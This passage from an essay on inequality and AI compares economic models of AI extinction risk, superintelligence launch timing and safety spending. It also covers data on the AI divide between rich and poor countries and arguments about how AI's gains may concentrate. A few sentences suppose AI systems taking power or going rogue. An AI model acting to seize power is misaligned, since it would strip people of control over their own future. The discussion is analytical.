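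All these models use the same weights in good times and bad, whereas hospitals change their priorities in an emergency. Hospitals often put the worst-off patients first in normal times, but New York's 2015 guidelines for an influenza pandemic aimed to save the most lives when ventilators were scarce. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) describes rules that become more utilitarian as society's overall welfare falls, and others that become more utilitarian as it rises. A donor who followed the hospitals' approach could give poor people strong priority when buying bed nets today, and much less when judging a plan to save as many people as possible in a disaster.

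### Preventing catastrophes for American taxpayers

Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending shows how much a model's result depends on whose lives it counts. They propose a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They expect it to lower the chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years, which is still well above the cost.

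Most of these assumptions are deliberately cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The weakest assumption is the size of the reduction. They support their cautious estimate by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours, and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If the true reduction is below about 0.06 points, the programme's costs exceed its benefits on their cautious figures for everything else.

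The calculation counts only American lives. Worldwide, the programme would save at least five million people in expectation, so the calculation leaves out more than 96% of the lives saved. Shulman and Thornley see a case for including them, and note that the Biden administration already counted harm to foreigners when it estimated the damage from carbon emissions.

How a model values foreign lives makes a large difference to its results. Suppose it also included the 811 million people in extreme poverty, about two and a half times the number of Americans. If the value of a life is proportional to income, at $1,095 a year compared with $50,000, they would add only about $35 billion to the $646 billion. With equity weights at η = 1, they would add about $1.6 trillion, the same as valuing their lives at the American figure.

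Counting everyone equally makes the programme look better, but it also makes bed nets a competing use of the money. At $400 billion for five million lives, the programme costs $80,000 per life saved, or $16,000 if it lowers the risk by 0.5 points. Nets save a life for about $5,000, but donors could never spend $400 billion on them at that price, because malaria kills about 610,000 people a year.

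These averages are a poor guide to the value of AI work, because most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, but don't estimate how much of the reduction in risk would come from that spending. Spending $10 billion on nets at $5,000 a life would save two million people. AI work would match that if it lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill five billion people by 0.04 percentage points.

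Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments to spend only what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might build sealed refuges or pay researchers to stay away from dangerous technologies. It would have to raise taxes, particularly on consumption, and cut programmes such as Social Security and medical care. Shulman and Thornley expect voters to reject this. Equity weights would strengthen the case against it, since these taxes and cuts would probably take a larger share of income from poorer citizens.

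Even the cheaper programme could be a bad deal for poor Americans if everyone paid the same amount. Each person would pay about $1,210 for protection worth $1,960 on average. If willingness to pay for safety is proportional to income, anyone with less than about 62% of the average income would pay more than the protection is worth to them. A tax proportional to income would avoid this, because everyone would pay about 62% of what the protection is worth to them.

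## Curved utility in models of AI growth and extinction

Advanced AI might either make everyone far richer or kill everyone, so anyone deciding whether to build it has to weigh extra income against lives. Economists who model this choice get very different answers depending on the income elasticity η.

### Jones's model of growth and risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the risk figure for illustration. After T years at growth rate g and yearly risk δ, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones assumes for simplicity that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then keep the same consumption forever.

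A utilitarian planner chooses T to make expected well-being as high as possible, with death counting as zero. Well-being at consumption c is:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η), or ū + ln c when η = 1

Jones writes γ where this formula has η. The parameter reflects only how money turns into well-being and gives no priority to the worse-off. The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones chooses it to fit the value of a statistical life in the United States, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average American's yearly consumption.

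The planner should keep running the AI as long as:

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If η = 1 and today's consumption is 1, v(c) equals 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when people consume 55 times as much as now. That takes 40 years, and by then there is a one in three chance that everyone has died. The gamble is still worth taking in this model because well-being would rise from 6 to 10, and a two-thirds chance of 10 is better than a certain 6.

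At η = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. At η = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, when the total risk is 2%. When η is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much consumption rises. At η = 2 the limit is 7 and the average American is already at 6, so more consumption can't add much.

The one-in-three result also depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth five years' consumption. It is already worth six, so the planner never starts, even at η = 1.

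### Infinite riches and longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking for each of several possible benefits.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
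|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When well-being is near its ceiling, even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives are worth a much larger risk, because extra years of life don't lose value as extra dollars do. In Jones's model, the value the planner places on the future is inversely proportional to the sum of the death rate and a net discount rate of 1%. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers that sum from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more and would alone justify a 25% risk.

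Caring more about the future can therefore either lower or raise the extinction risk a planner will accept. At η = 2, discounting the future less lowers the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also doubles lifespans, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%. But Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so in this model longer lives also make the population grow faster, and part of the benefit goes to extra people. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

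### Spending to lower the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer. In response to COVID-19, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones doesn't claim that the COVID-19 response was the right size, but the usual value of an American life, $10 million, also supports high spending, because it makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5% to 10% of income a year if the money removed the whole risk.

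Nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk, so Jones runs the model 10 million times, varying assumptions such as the size of the risk (from zero to 2%) and the share of it that spending could ever remove (from none to all). Spending at least 1% of GDP a year is best in 65% of the runs, even though these runs give no weight to future generations. The best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. In 33% of the runs, the best amount is zero, because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. If the planner also gives some weight to one future generation, the 65% rises to 84%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't measure how likely such spending is to be worthwhile.

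The recommended amounts also look too high by Jones's own value of life. In the main example, the risk is 1%. Spending can cut it by at most half, and spending a whole year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. The March 2025 draft recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. That costs about $134,000 per person, but at $10 million a life the reduction is worth only about $33,000. The formula seems to compare the benefit with one year's spending instead of ten. On these assumptions, even the first dollar spent would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. If the risk were 5%, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, the first dollar would buy about two dollars' worth. Heavy spending can therefore still be justified, but only if the risk is higher or safety work is more effective than in Jones's main example.

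### A much lower tolerance for risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with a world in which AI makes all the important decisions. They think explosive growth would require this, since slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If the AI's goals fit human welfare, consumption grows by 30% a year. If they don't, everyone dies at once. With a 3% discount rate, the highest risk worth taking is:

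| η | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider η = 1.5 realistic. They also model dangers that appear later, for example because an AI that starts out with good goals can't correct them when circumstances change. At that value of η, their planner would accept AI that was certain to cause extinction only if the extinction was at least 196 years away.

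Growiec and Prettner's acceptable extinction risk of 0.28% is far below Jones's 4.9%, even though Jones's figure comes from a more sharply curved function. The main reason is that the models value being alive differently. Growiec and Prettner set well-being at zero at the subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. Well-being is then so close to its ceiling that more wealth adds almost nothing. If subsistence were $500 a year and people consumed $47,000 on average, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 6%. Growiec and Prettner urge caution, partly because people's willingness to shift consumption between years may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

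They also calculate that, even at η = 1, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of everyone's consumption, every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. For someone well off, this is less extreme than it sounds, because 30% growth would make up the loss in about seven years. But someone at the extreme poverty line would be left with $137 a year and probably wouldn't live that long.

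### What the average person leaves out

The calculations in all three papers use one representative person. Jones points out that poor people would be more willing to gamble their lives on much higher living standards, because extra consumption does more for them. At η = 1 and a yearly risk of 2%, the average American would never start the AI, but someone who consumes a fiftieth as much would run it for 29 years and accept a 44% chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner's formula gives a similar contrast. With subsistence at $500 a year and η = 1.5, someone at the extreme poverty line would accept a risk of about 46%, compared with 6% for the average person. Both results assume that poor people's consumption grows as fast as everyone else's.

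Jones's more sharply curved utility functions can't describe the well-being of very poor people. At η = 2, well-being falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. The 3.7 billion people who live on less than $8.30 a day have at most about $3,000 a year, so the function would count their lives as worse than death. A planner who applied it to the whole world would conclude that extinction would benefit these people. A global model needs a function that fits both poor people's lives and Americans' willingness to pay for safety.

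Growiec and Prettner give a general formula that includes a parameter for aversion to inequality, with maximin as the extreme case, but they don't use it in their calculations. They also warn that an AI built to promote human welfare might weigh equality differently from many of the people it affects, so an outcome that is good on average could still be bad for many people.

The earlier example of the poor adult and the rich adult shows what giving priority to the worst-off adds. Without the AI, the poor adult would reach a lifetime total of 25, or 15 if they died now, and the rich adult would reach 70, or 40 if they died now. Suppose that if AI goes well, their combined total rises from 95 to 200, either because both reach 100 or because the rich adult reaches 175 while the poor adult stays at 25. The table shows the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching the AI is still worthwhile.

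| View | Both gain | Only the rich adult gains |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 72% | 72% |
| Ex ante prioritarian, γ = 1 | 79% | 61% |
| Ex ante prioritarian, γ = 2 | 83% | 35% |
| Ex post prioritarian, γ = 1 | 62% | 46% |
| Ex post prioritarian, γ = 2 | 48% | 19% |

If both the poor adult and the rich adult gain, ex ante priority favours the gamble, because it gives more weight to the prospects of the poor adult, who would accept a risk of up to 88%, than to those of the rich adult, who would accept only 50%. Ex post priority still counts against the gamble, because it gives a lot of weight to a life that ends at 15 and little to the last part of a rise to 100. If only the rich adult gains, both kinds of priority favour caution, and the poor adult has no reason to accept any risk. In this example, concern for the worst-off supports faster AI only if they share the gains and the extra weight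 applies to people's prospects.

### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The patient can wait for a safer operation but may die first. If people have 40 years left on average, about one in 40 dies each year. Waiting is then worthwhile only while each year of safety work lowers the risk from launching by roughly two percentage points or more.

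The best delay therefore depends on how high the risk is and how quickly it falls. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, Bostrom's figures are:

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Count years of life equally | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| Discount the future by 3% a year | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| Discount by 3%, and life is twice as good after launch | Launch at once | Wait 6.7 years |

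Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to test. In many of the more detailed models, it is therefore best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. The results also depend on superintelligence making lives very long. If it added only 20 years to the average life, without improving its quality, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch would fall from 97% to 33%.

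Bostrom's argument that priority to the worse-off favours an earlier launch also depends on time, since people who are old or sick may not live to see a later, safer launch. But the effect may be modest. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's basic formula gives a delay of 7.2 years for people with 30 years left and 11.2 years for people with 50. If only years of life count, even extreme priority to people with 30 years left would shorten the 9.4-year delay in the table by only about two years. A large improvement in their quality of life would shorten it further. Bostrom's argument also takes an ex ante approach, giving extra weight to people's interests as they stand before the launch. The example of the two adults shows that an ex post prioritarian might disagree.

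Another exception is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which years beyond about 70 add little to a life. The young are then the worst-off because they haven't yet had their 70 years. An early launch might deprive them of those years, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks long lives seem less valuable mainly when old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

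### Whether delay harms the poor

If superintelligence would cure most diseases, more people die with every year of delay, and poor people have fewer years left to live. This is a serious argument against slowing AI down, but it assumes that the cures would reach the poor. Bostrom's model gives everyone the same benefits, and he sets aside the question of which countries and individuals would gain most. Malaria gives some reason for doubt, since it still kills many children even though bed nets are cheap. AI might make treatment cheap enough to reach the poor anyway, but someone who wants to prevent these deaths can also pay for nets now, without increasing the risk of extinction.

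Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, who were central to his earlier work. In 2003, Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Haggstrom also thinks that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the point matters because Bostrom's calculation assumes that people mainly want more years of good life for themselves.

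Haggstrom's other objection is about consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. Such a majority would be hard to reach without many of the world's poorer people, so this requirement would give the poor a say in a decision that a few companies and governments might otherwise make for them. It wouldn't necessarily lead to delay. If poor people expected to share the gains, they might accept more risk than the rich, as Jones suggests. They would have good reason to refuse if they didn't expect to share them.

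Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and that even a delay of the right length could do harm if governments carried it out badly. A pause might push AI development into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. The poor would then wait longer for any benefits without being any safer.

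## How AI's benefits and risks divide between rich and poor countries

People in rich countries use today's AI far more than people in poor countries, and most of the computing power behind it is in the United States and China. This casts doubt on the assumption in Bostrom's model that everyone would share AI's gains equally. But these measurements come from AI's early years, and forecasts of its effect on incomes rest on weaker evidence.

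### Who uses AI

Microsoft regularly estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which covers 147 economies and adjusts anonymized data from Microsoft's products for how many people have computers and how many use phones instead. The table's 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), and its first-quarter figures come from the *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The latest figures come from 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Microsoft's data.

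| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

In the second half of 2025, AI adoption grew by nearly twice as many percentage points in the Global North as in the Global South, and Microsoft says the divide is widening. Relative to where each group started, however, growth was almost the same, at 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South. The ratio between their adoption rates has barely changed since.

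AI use in the poorest countries is also well below the average for the South. According to *The Next Great Divergence*, an explainer by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), two in three people use AI tools in some high-income economies, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries. UNDP also says that nearly 70% of AI's 1.2 billion users live in developing countries. Both can be true because developing countries have more than 80% of the world's people, and a few of them, such as China and India, have very large populations. All such figures are rough. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft's coverage is especially limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

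Anthropic's usage index for its model, Claude, divides a country's share of use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with average use scores 1. In 2025, Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. By February 2026, India scored 0.28 and ranked 98th of 116 countries, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026). Anthropic (2026) found that the top 20 countries' share of per-person use had risen from 45% to 48%.

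Income predicts much of the difference in Claude use between countries. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person tends to score 0.7% higher on its index of Claude use. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use about five times as much Claude per person. But Claude is only one product, and the correlation doesn't show that income causes the difference. The index also doesn't measure whether Claude makes anyone richer.

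Data on ChatGPT are more mixed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the user base is becoming more global. However, OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) finds that, among more than 70 countries with high ChatGPT use, some use three times as much of its advanced reasoning per person as others. OpenAI says income alone doesn't explain the gap.

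Some obstacles to using AI are much older than AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basic requirements (electricity, an internet connection and a computing device). Use is also lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also identifies weak skills, management and institutions as obstacles. It recommends that developing countries adapt cheap, task-specific tools to local languages instead of trying to build frontier models.

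### Who owns the computing power

Ownership of AI is much more concentrated than its use. The same Microsoft research, from November 2025, found that the United States and China had 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, and that only seven countries, none of them low-income, had produced frontier-level models. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, estimated in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, did 40% of the world's corporate research and development.

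A clinic in Kenya can pay to use an AI model without owning a data centre. But most of the profit goes to shareholders elsewhere, Kenya's government can tax little of it, and the developer can raise the price or withdraw the service. Models that anyone may download reduce this dependence, though running the largest ones still takes expensive chips and reliable electricity.

### Forecasts of a wider gap

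Nobody has yet measured an effect of AI on the income gap between rich and poor countries. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) says that "unmanaged" AI could increase inequality between countries and that, without strong policy action, this could reverse a long narrowing of gaps in development. It argues that countries start from very different positions, so those with good connectivity, skills and computing power will gain first and can build on their lead. Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, opens *The Next Great Divergence*, a set of slides on the report, with a warning about technology forecasts, using the example of Thomas Edison's prediction that films would replace books in schools.

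In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), model the world economy on the assumption that a country's gains depend on how much of its work AI can do, how well prepared it is and whether it can get the technology. In their model, low-income countries gain, but AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies. Better preparation and access narrow the difference but probably don't close it.

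Part of the reason is that a smaller share of people in poor countries have jobs AI can affect. *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga et al., 2024), also from the IMF, estimates that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. A chatbot is unlikely to replace someone who farms a small plot by hand, or to make them much more productive. If AI spreads to cheap robots, these estimates will be too low.

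An older IMF paper, *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso and colleagues, 2020), also concludes that the gap between rich and poor countries will widen, but for a different reason. It assumes that robots can easily replace workers. Rich countries have the most to gain from using robots because their wages are high, so investment flows there and cheap labour stops being an advantage. Poor countries could then lose in absolute terms for a time. Because the two papers give different causes, a government preparing for one of these futures would not necessarily be ready for the other.

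UNCTAD's best-known projection is that the AI market will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. This is a forecast of sales and does not by itself show how the gains will divide between rich and poor countries, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of divergence.

All these projections could understate how much poor countries would gain from AI. A very cheap AI doctor or teacher would be worth most where doctors and teachers are scarce. The IMF models mostly measure output, so they would miss part of that benefit.

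### Call centres

Call centres are the best early test of whether AI takes jobs from poorer countries, because language models are good at talking to customers and firms in rich countries have spent decades moving this work abroad.

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 report by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, finds that global call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after not doing so in any of the previous 62. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. That timing suggests AI is part of the cause, but it doesn't rule out others.

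The Philippine industry is still growing. The economist J.C. Punongbayan reports in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that contact centres and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. Revenue is also growing, though Ammachchi notes in *The Philippine Paradox* (2026) that job growth is slowing.

Both sets of figures can be right, because a worldwide total can fall while one country gains, and the Philippine count includes business services other than answering calls. AI may even have helped move work there. Economists who spoke to Fortune (2026) said that an early AI translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%, and that better translation could also make it easier to hire people in other countries. Punongbayan warns that AI may have reduced employment even though the industry grew, since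 firms might have hired more without it. The industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million, but he thinks the original was too ambitious anyway because it required growth of 9.6% a year. Proposed American restrictions on offshore call centres could also be discouraging investment.

Revelio finds that in middle-income countries only 10.8% of call-centre workers who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, or software and data roles, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These workers are mostly not among the world's poorest, but call centres have been a way into secure office work, particularly for women and young people, so losing them removes one of a country's routes out of poverty.

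### Trials of AI tools for poor people

The evidence that AI tools help people in poor countries is growing, but it is much weaker than the evidence for bed nets. Much of it consists of examples from developers. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that the World Health Organization's Africa office used to need up to a day to produce a situation report on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and with Claude needs less than an hour. In Burkina Faso, a team used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Staff also found that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. Information like this could save lives, but nobody has counted how many it has saved or established what would have happened without it.

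Controlled studies exist for a few tools:

- In health, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Clinicians whose software included an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study didn't find a clear difference in how patients fared afterwards. OpenAI ran it jointly with the company that owns the clinics.
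- In schooling, De Simone and colleagues (2025) tested six weeks of after-school English lessons with a chatbot in Nigeria, in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. Students offered a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who were not, a large gain for so short a programme. But the comparison group had no extra lessons at all, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching.
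- In business, Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser on WhatsApp, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. On average it made no difference. Those whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by roughly 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse.

The Kenyan business trial matters most to someone who gives priority to the worst-off, because a tool can reach poor people and still widen the gaps among them. But it's a single trial of one tool, and models have improved a great deal since. The Nigerian result is also limited, because the students were already in secondary school in a city. Anthropic (2026) finds that coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in the poorest countries than elsewhere, but the people who use Claude there are unlikely to be the poorest.

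In 2025 India's government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. Burlig and colleagues had earlier run a trial in 250 Indian villages and found that farmers change what they plant and spend when they get such a forecast, but the trial's forecasts came from an older method. If the AI forecasts are at least as accurate, they could be very good value, since one more text message costs almost nothing.

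None of these studies reports a cost per death averted, so a donor can't yet set them beside nets at $5,000 a life.

### Which harms fall hardest on poor countries

Extinction would kill everyone, but a smaller catastrophe might not harm everyone equally. The best historical guide is the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920. Murray and colleagues (2006) used death records from that pandemic to estimate that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed about 62 million people, 96% of them in the developing world. Developing countries had about four-fifths of the world's population, so a person there would have been more than five times as likely to die as someone in a developed country. Income explained about half of the variation in death rates in the 1918 to 1920 pandemic.

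If AI helped someone create such a virus, the deaths would probably follow a similar pattern. Vaccines would be of limited help because they can be slow to reach poor countries. By the end of 2021, about a year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

If half the victims of an engineered pandemic were as badly off as the people aid helps, giving priority to the worse-off, however strong, could at most halve the value of preventing the pandemic relative to aid. The same priority could cut the relative value of preventing extinction to a tenth. So if work on AI-assisted pandemics and work on an AI takeover that kills everyone would prevent the same number of deaths per dollar, a donor who cares most about the poor has a stronger reason to fund the pandemic work.

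It is harder to say how the risk from cyberattacks divides between rich and poor countries. Criminals used ransomware against nearly 30 Costa Rican public bodies in 2022, and the government declared a national emergency. Soon afterwards, another attack forced the public health service to shut down its computer systems. Costa Rica is much richer than most developing countries, and a poorer one would have had fewer specialists to call on. AI makes such attacks cheaper, but it also helps defenders. Anthropic says that defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Everyone can benefit from the repairs if they install them, but organisations without technical staff are often slow to do so. The poorest countries, however, have fewer digital systems to attack, and ransomware can do little harm to a hospital that keeps its records on paper. Middle-income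 countries may therefore be the most exposed, because they have put their services online without yet being able to protect them.

### Who decides

More than four-fifths of the people human extinction would kill live outside high-income countries, and their governments have little influence over the development of advanced AI. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a United Nations advisory body looked at seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

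Membership is an imperfect measure of influence, since these initiatives mostly produce voluntary principles. Many people in rich countries would say they have no control over AI companies either, but American voters can at least elect a government with legal power over the leading developers. Malawi can ban an AI product from its own market, but that doesn't protect its people from a virus or a rogue AI system that originates elsewhere. The European Union can make developers change their behaviour by threatening to shut them out of its large market, but Malawi's market is too small for that.

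In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members from around the world, and a regular dialogue open to every member state. Poor countries can use both to learn about AI's risks and object to them, but neither can stop a company or government from taking those risks.

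## The egalitarian argument for governing how AI's gains are shared

Bed nets and work on extinction risk both leave open who will own advanced AI and who will benefit from it. An egalitarian might think this matters more than either, for the following reasons:

1. AI may greatly widen inequality between people around the world.
2. That inequality may become very hard to reverse.
3. Lasting inequality is bad in itself, or because it lets some people dominate others.
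4. What people do now can change who receives AI's gains.
5. So egalitarians should give work on sharing those gains high priority, perhaps above both preventing extinction and present aid.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a problem can be large and lasting and working on it can still be a poor use of a donor's money. The argument also needs a premise about how much each dollar achieves, and nobody has good evidence for one.

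### How AI could widen the gap

Poor countries mostly sell labour and natural resources, so technology that replaces either can hurt them. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, model this with a standard formula for world output:

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Here K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. AI that takes over some of workers' tasks raises α. Suppose α rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and there are two units of capital per worker, with units defined so that firms gain from the new technology when there is more than one per worker. World output rises by 15%, but wages fall by 18%, and so does the income of a country that owns no capital. With more than about 5.4 units of capital per worker, wages would rise instead.

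The fall in wages may be temporary. Higher returns on capital encourage people to build more of it, which raises wages again if capital and labour are the only inputs. But if land or natural resources are scarce, their owners may take the gains and leave workers permanently worse off.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) likewise argue that automation benefits owners of capital as well as skilled workers, so studies of wages alone miss part of the rise in inequality. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth keeps concentrating unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war destroys it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel say they think he was wrong about the past, because extra tools are worth little without workers to use them, so accumulating capital lowered its returns and raised wages. But they argue that once robots can do all the work, this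 no longer happens, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the robots.

Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to give underused workers better equipment. Each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Oil and minerals would not help much, since natural resources account for only about 5% of world income.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies that labour's share of income falls to zero only if machines can replace people perfectly at everything, or if capital grows without limit. Rapid progress makes last year's machines obsolete, and the cost of replacing them could stop capital from growing. Capital's share of income might then settle at 60% or 70%.

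Albrecht's objection weakens the most extreme forecast, but the egalitarian argument doesn't depend on it. Suppose the people of a poor country earn 5% of the world's labour income and 0.5% of its capital income. The table shows what happens to them as capital's share rises from 30%.

| Capital's share of world income | Country's share of world income | Country's income if world income rises tenfold |
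|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.65% | 10 times today's |
| 70% | 1.85% | 5.1 times today's |
| 100% | 0.5% | 1.4 times today's |

Even at 70%, the country's share of world income falls by half. But its people become richer in every row, which affects whether non-egalitarians should object.

### How inequality could become permanent

Ownership can lock in inequality. If one fortune earns 7% a year, another earns 5%, and the owners reinvest everything, the ratio between the fortunes grows 6.6-fold in a century. Trammell and Patel expect such differences to persist because large investors can buy into private companies that small savers can't. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. In the past, great fortunes shrank when heirs spent them or new entrepreneurs overtook them. AI could take over the entrepreneurs' role, and trusts could prevent heirs from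 spending the money.

Workers could also lose their bargaining power. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that the Industrial Revolution increased demand for workers, whose economic gains then shifted politics in their favour. AI that replaces workers could do the opposite, because people can't use strikes as leverage if nobody needs their work, and a government with robot soldiers doesn't need their loyalty.

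Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They think redistribution should get easier while democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. They also suggest that ordinary people might keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, though hopefully not enough to destroy the world. This seems a dangerous basis for equality, since technology that lets many people threaten serious harm could also let one of them cause a catastrophe.

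The most worrying possibility is that a few states or companies control the most advanced systems. If capital can grow without workers, the country that attracts the most might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. Other countries could then do little to make it share. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, lists other decisions that might become permanent, including the design of a world government, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space.

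Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Trammell and Patel assume humans will still control AI and courts will still enforce property rights, even over whole galaxies. If AIs or a small group took power, legal ownership would protect nobody. This is a good reason to doubt that wealth alone could lock in inequality for very long. It also suggests that control over AI could lock in inequality more securely, because whoever controlled AI could decide whose property rights to respect.

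### Unequal shares and unequal power

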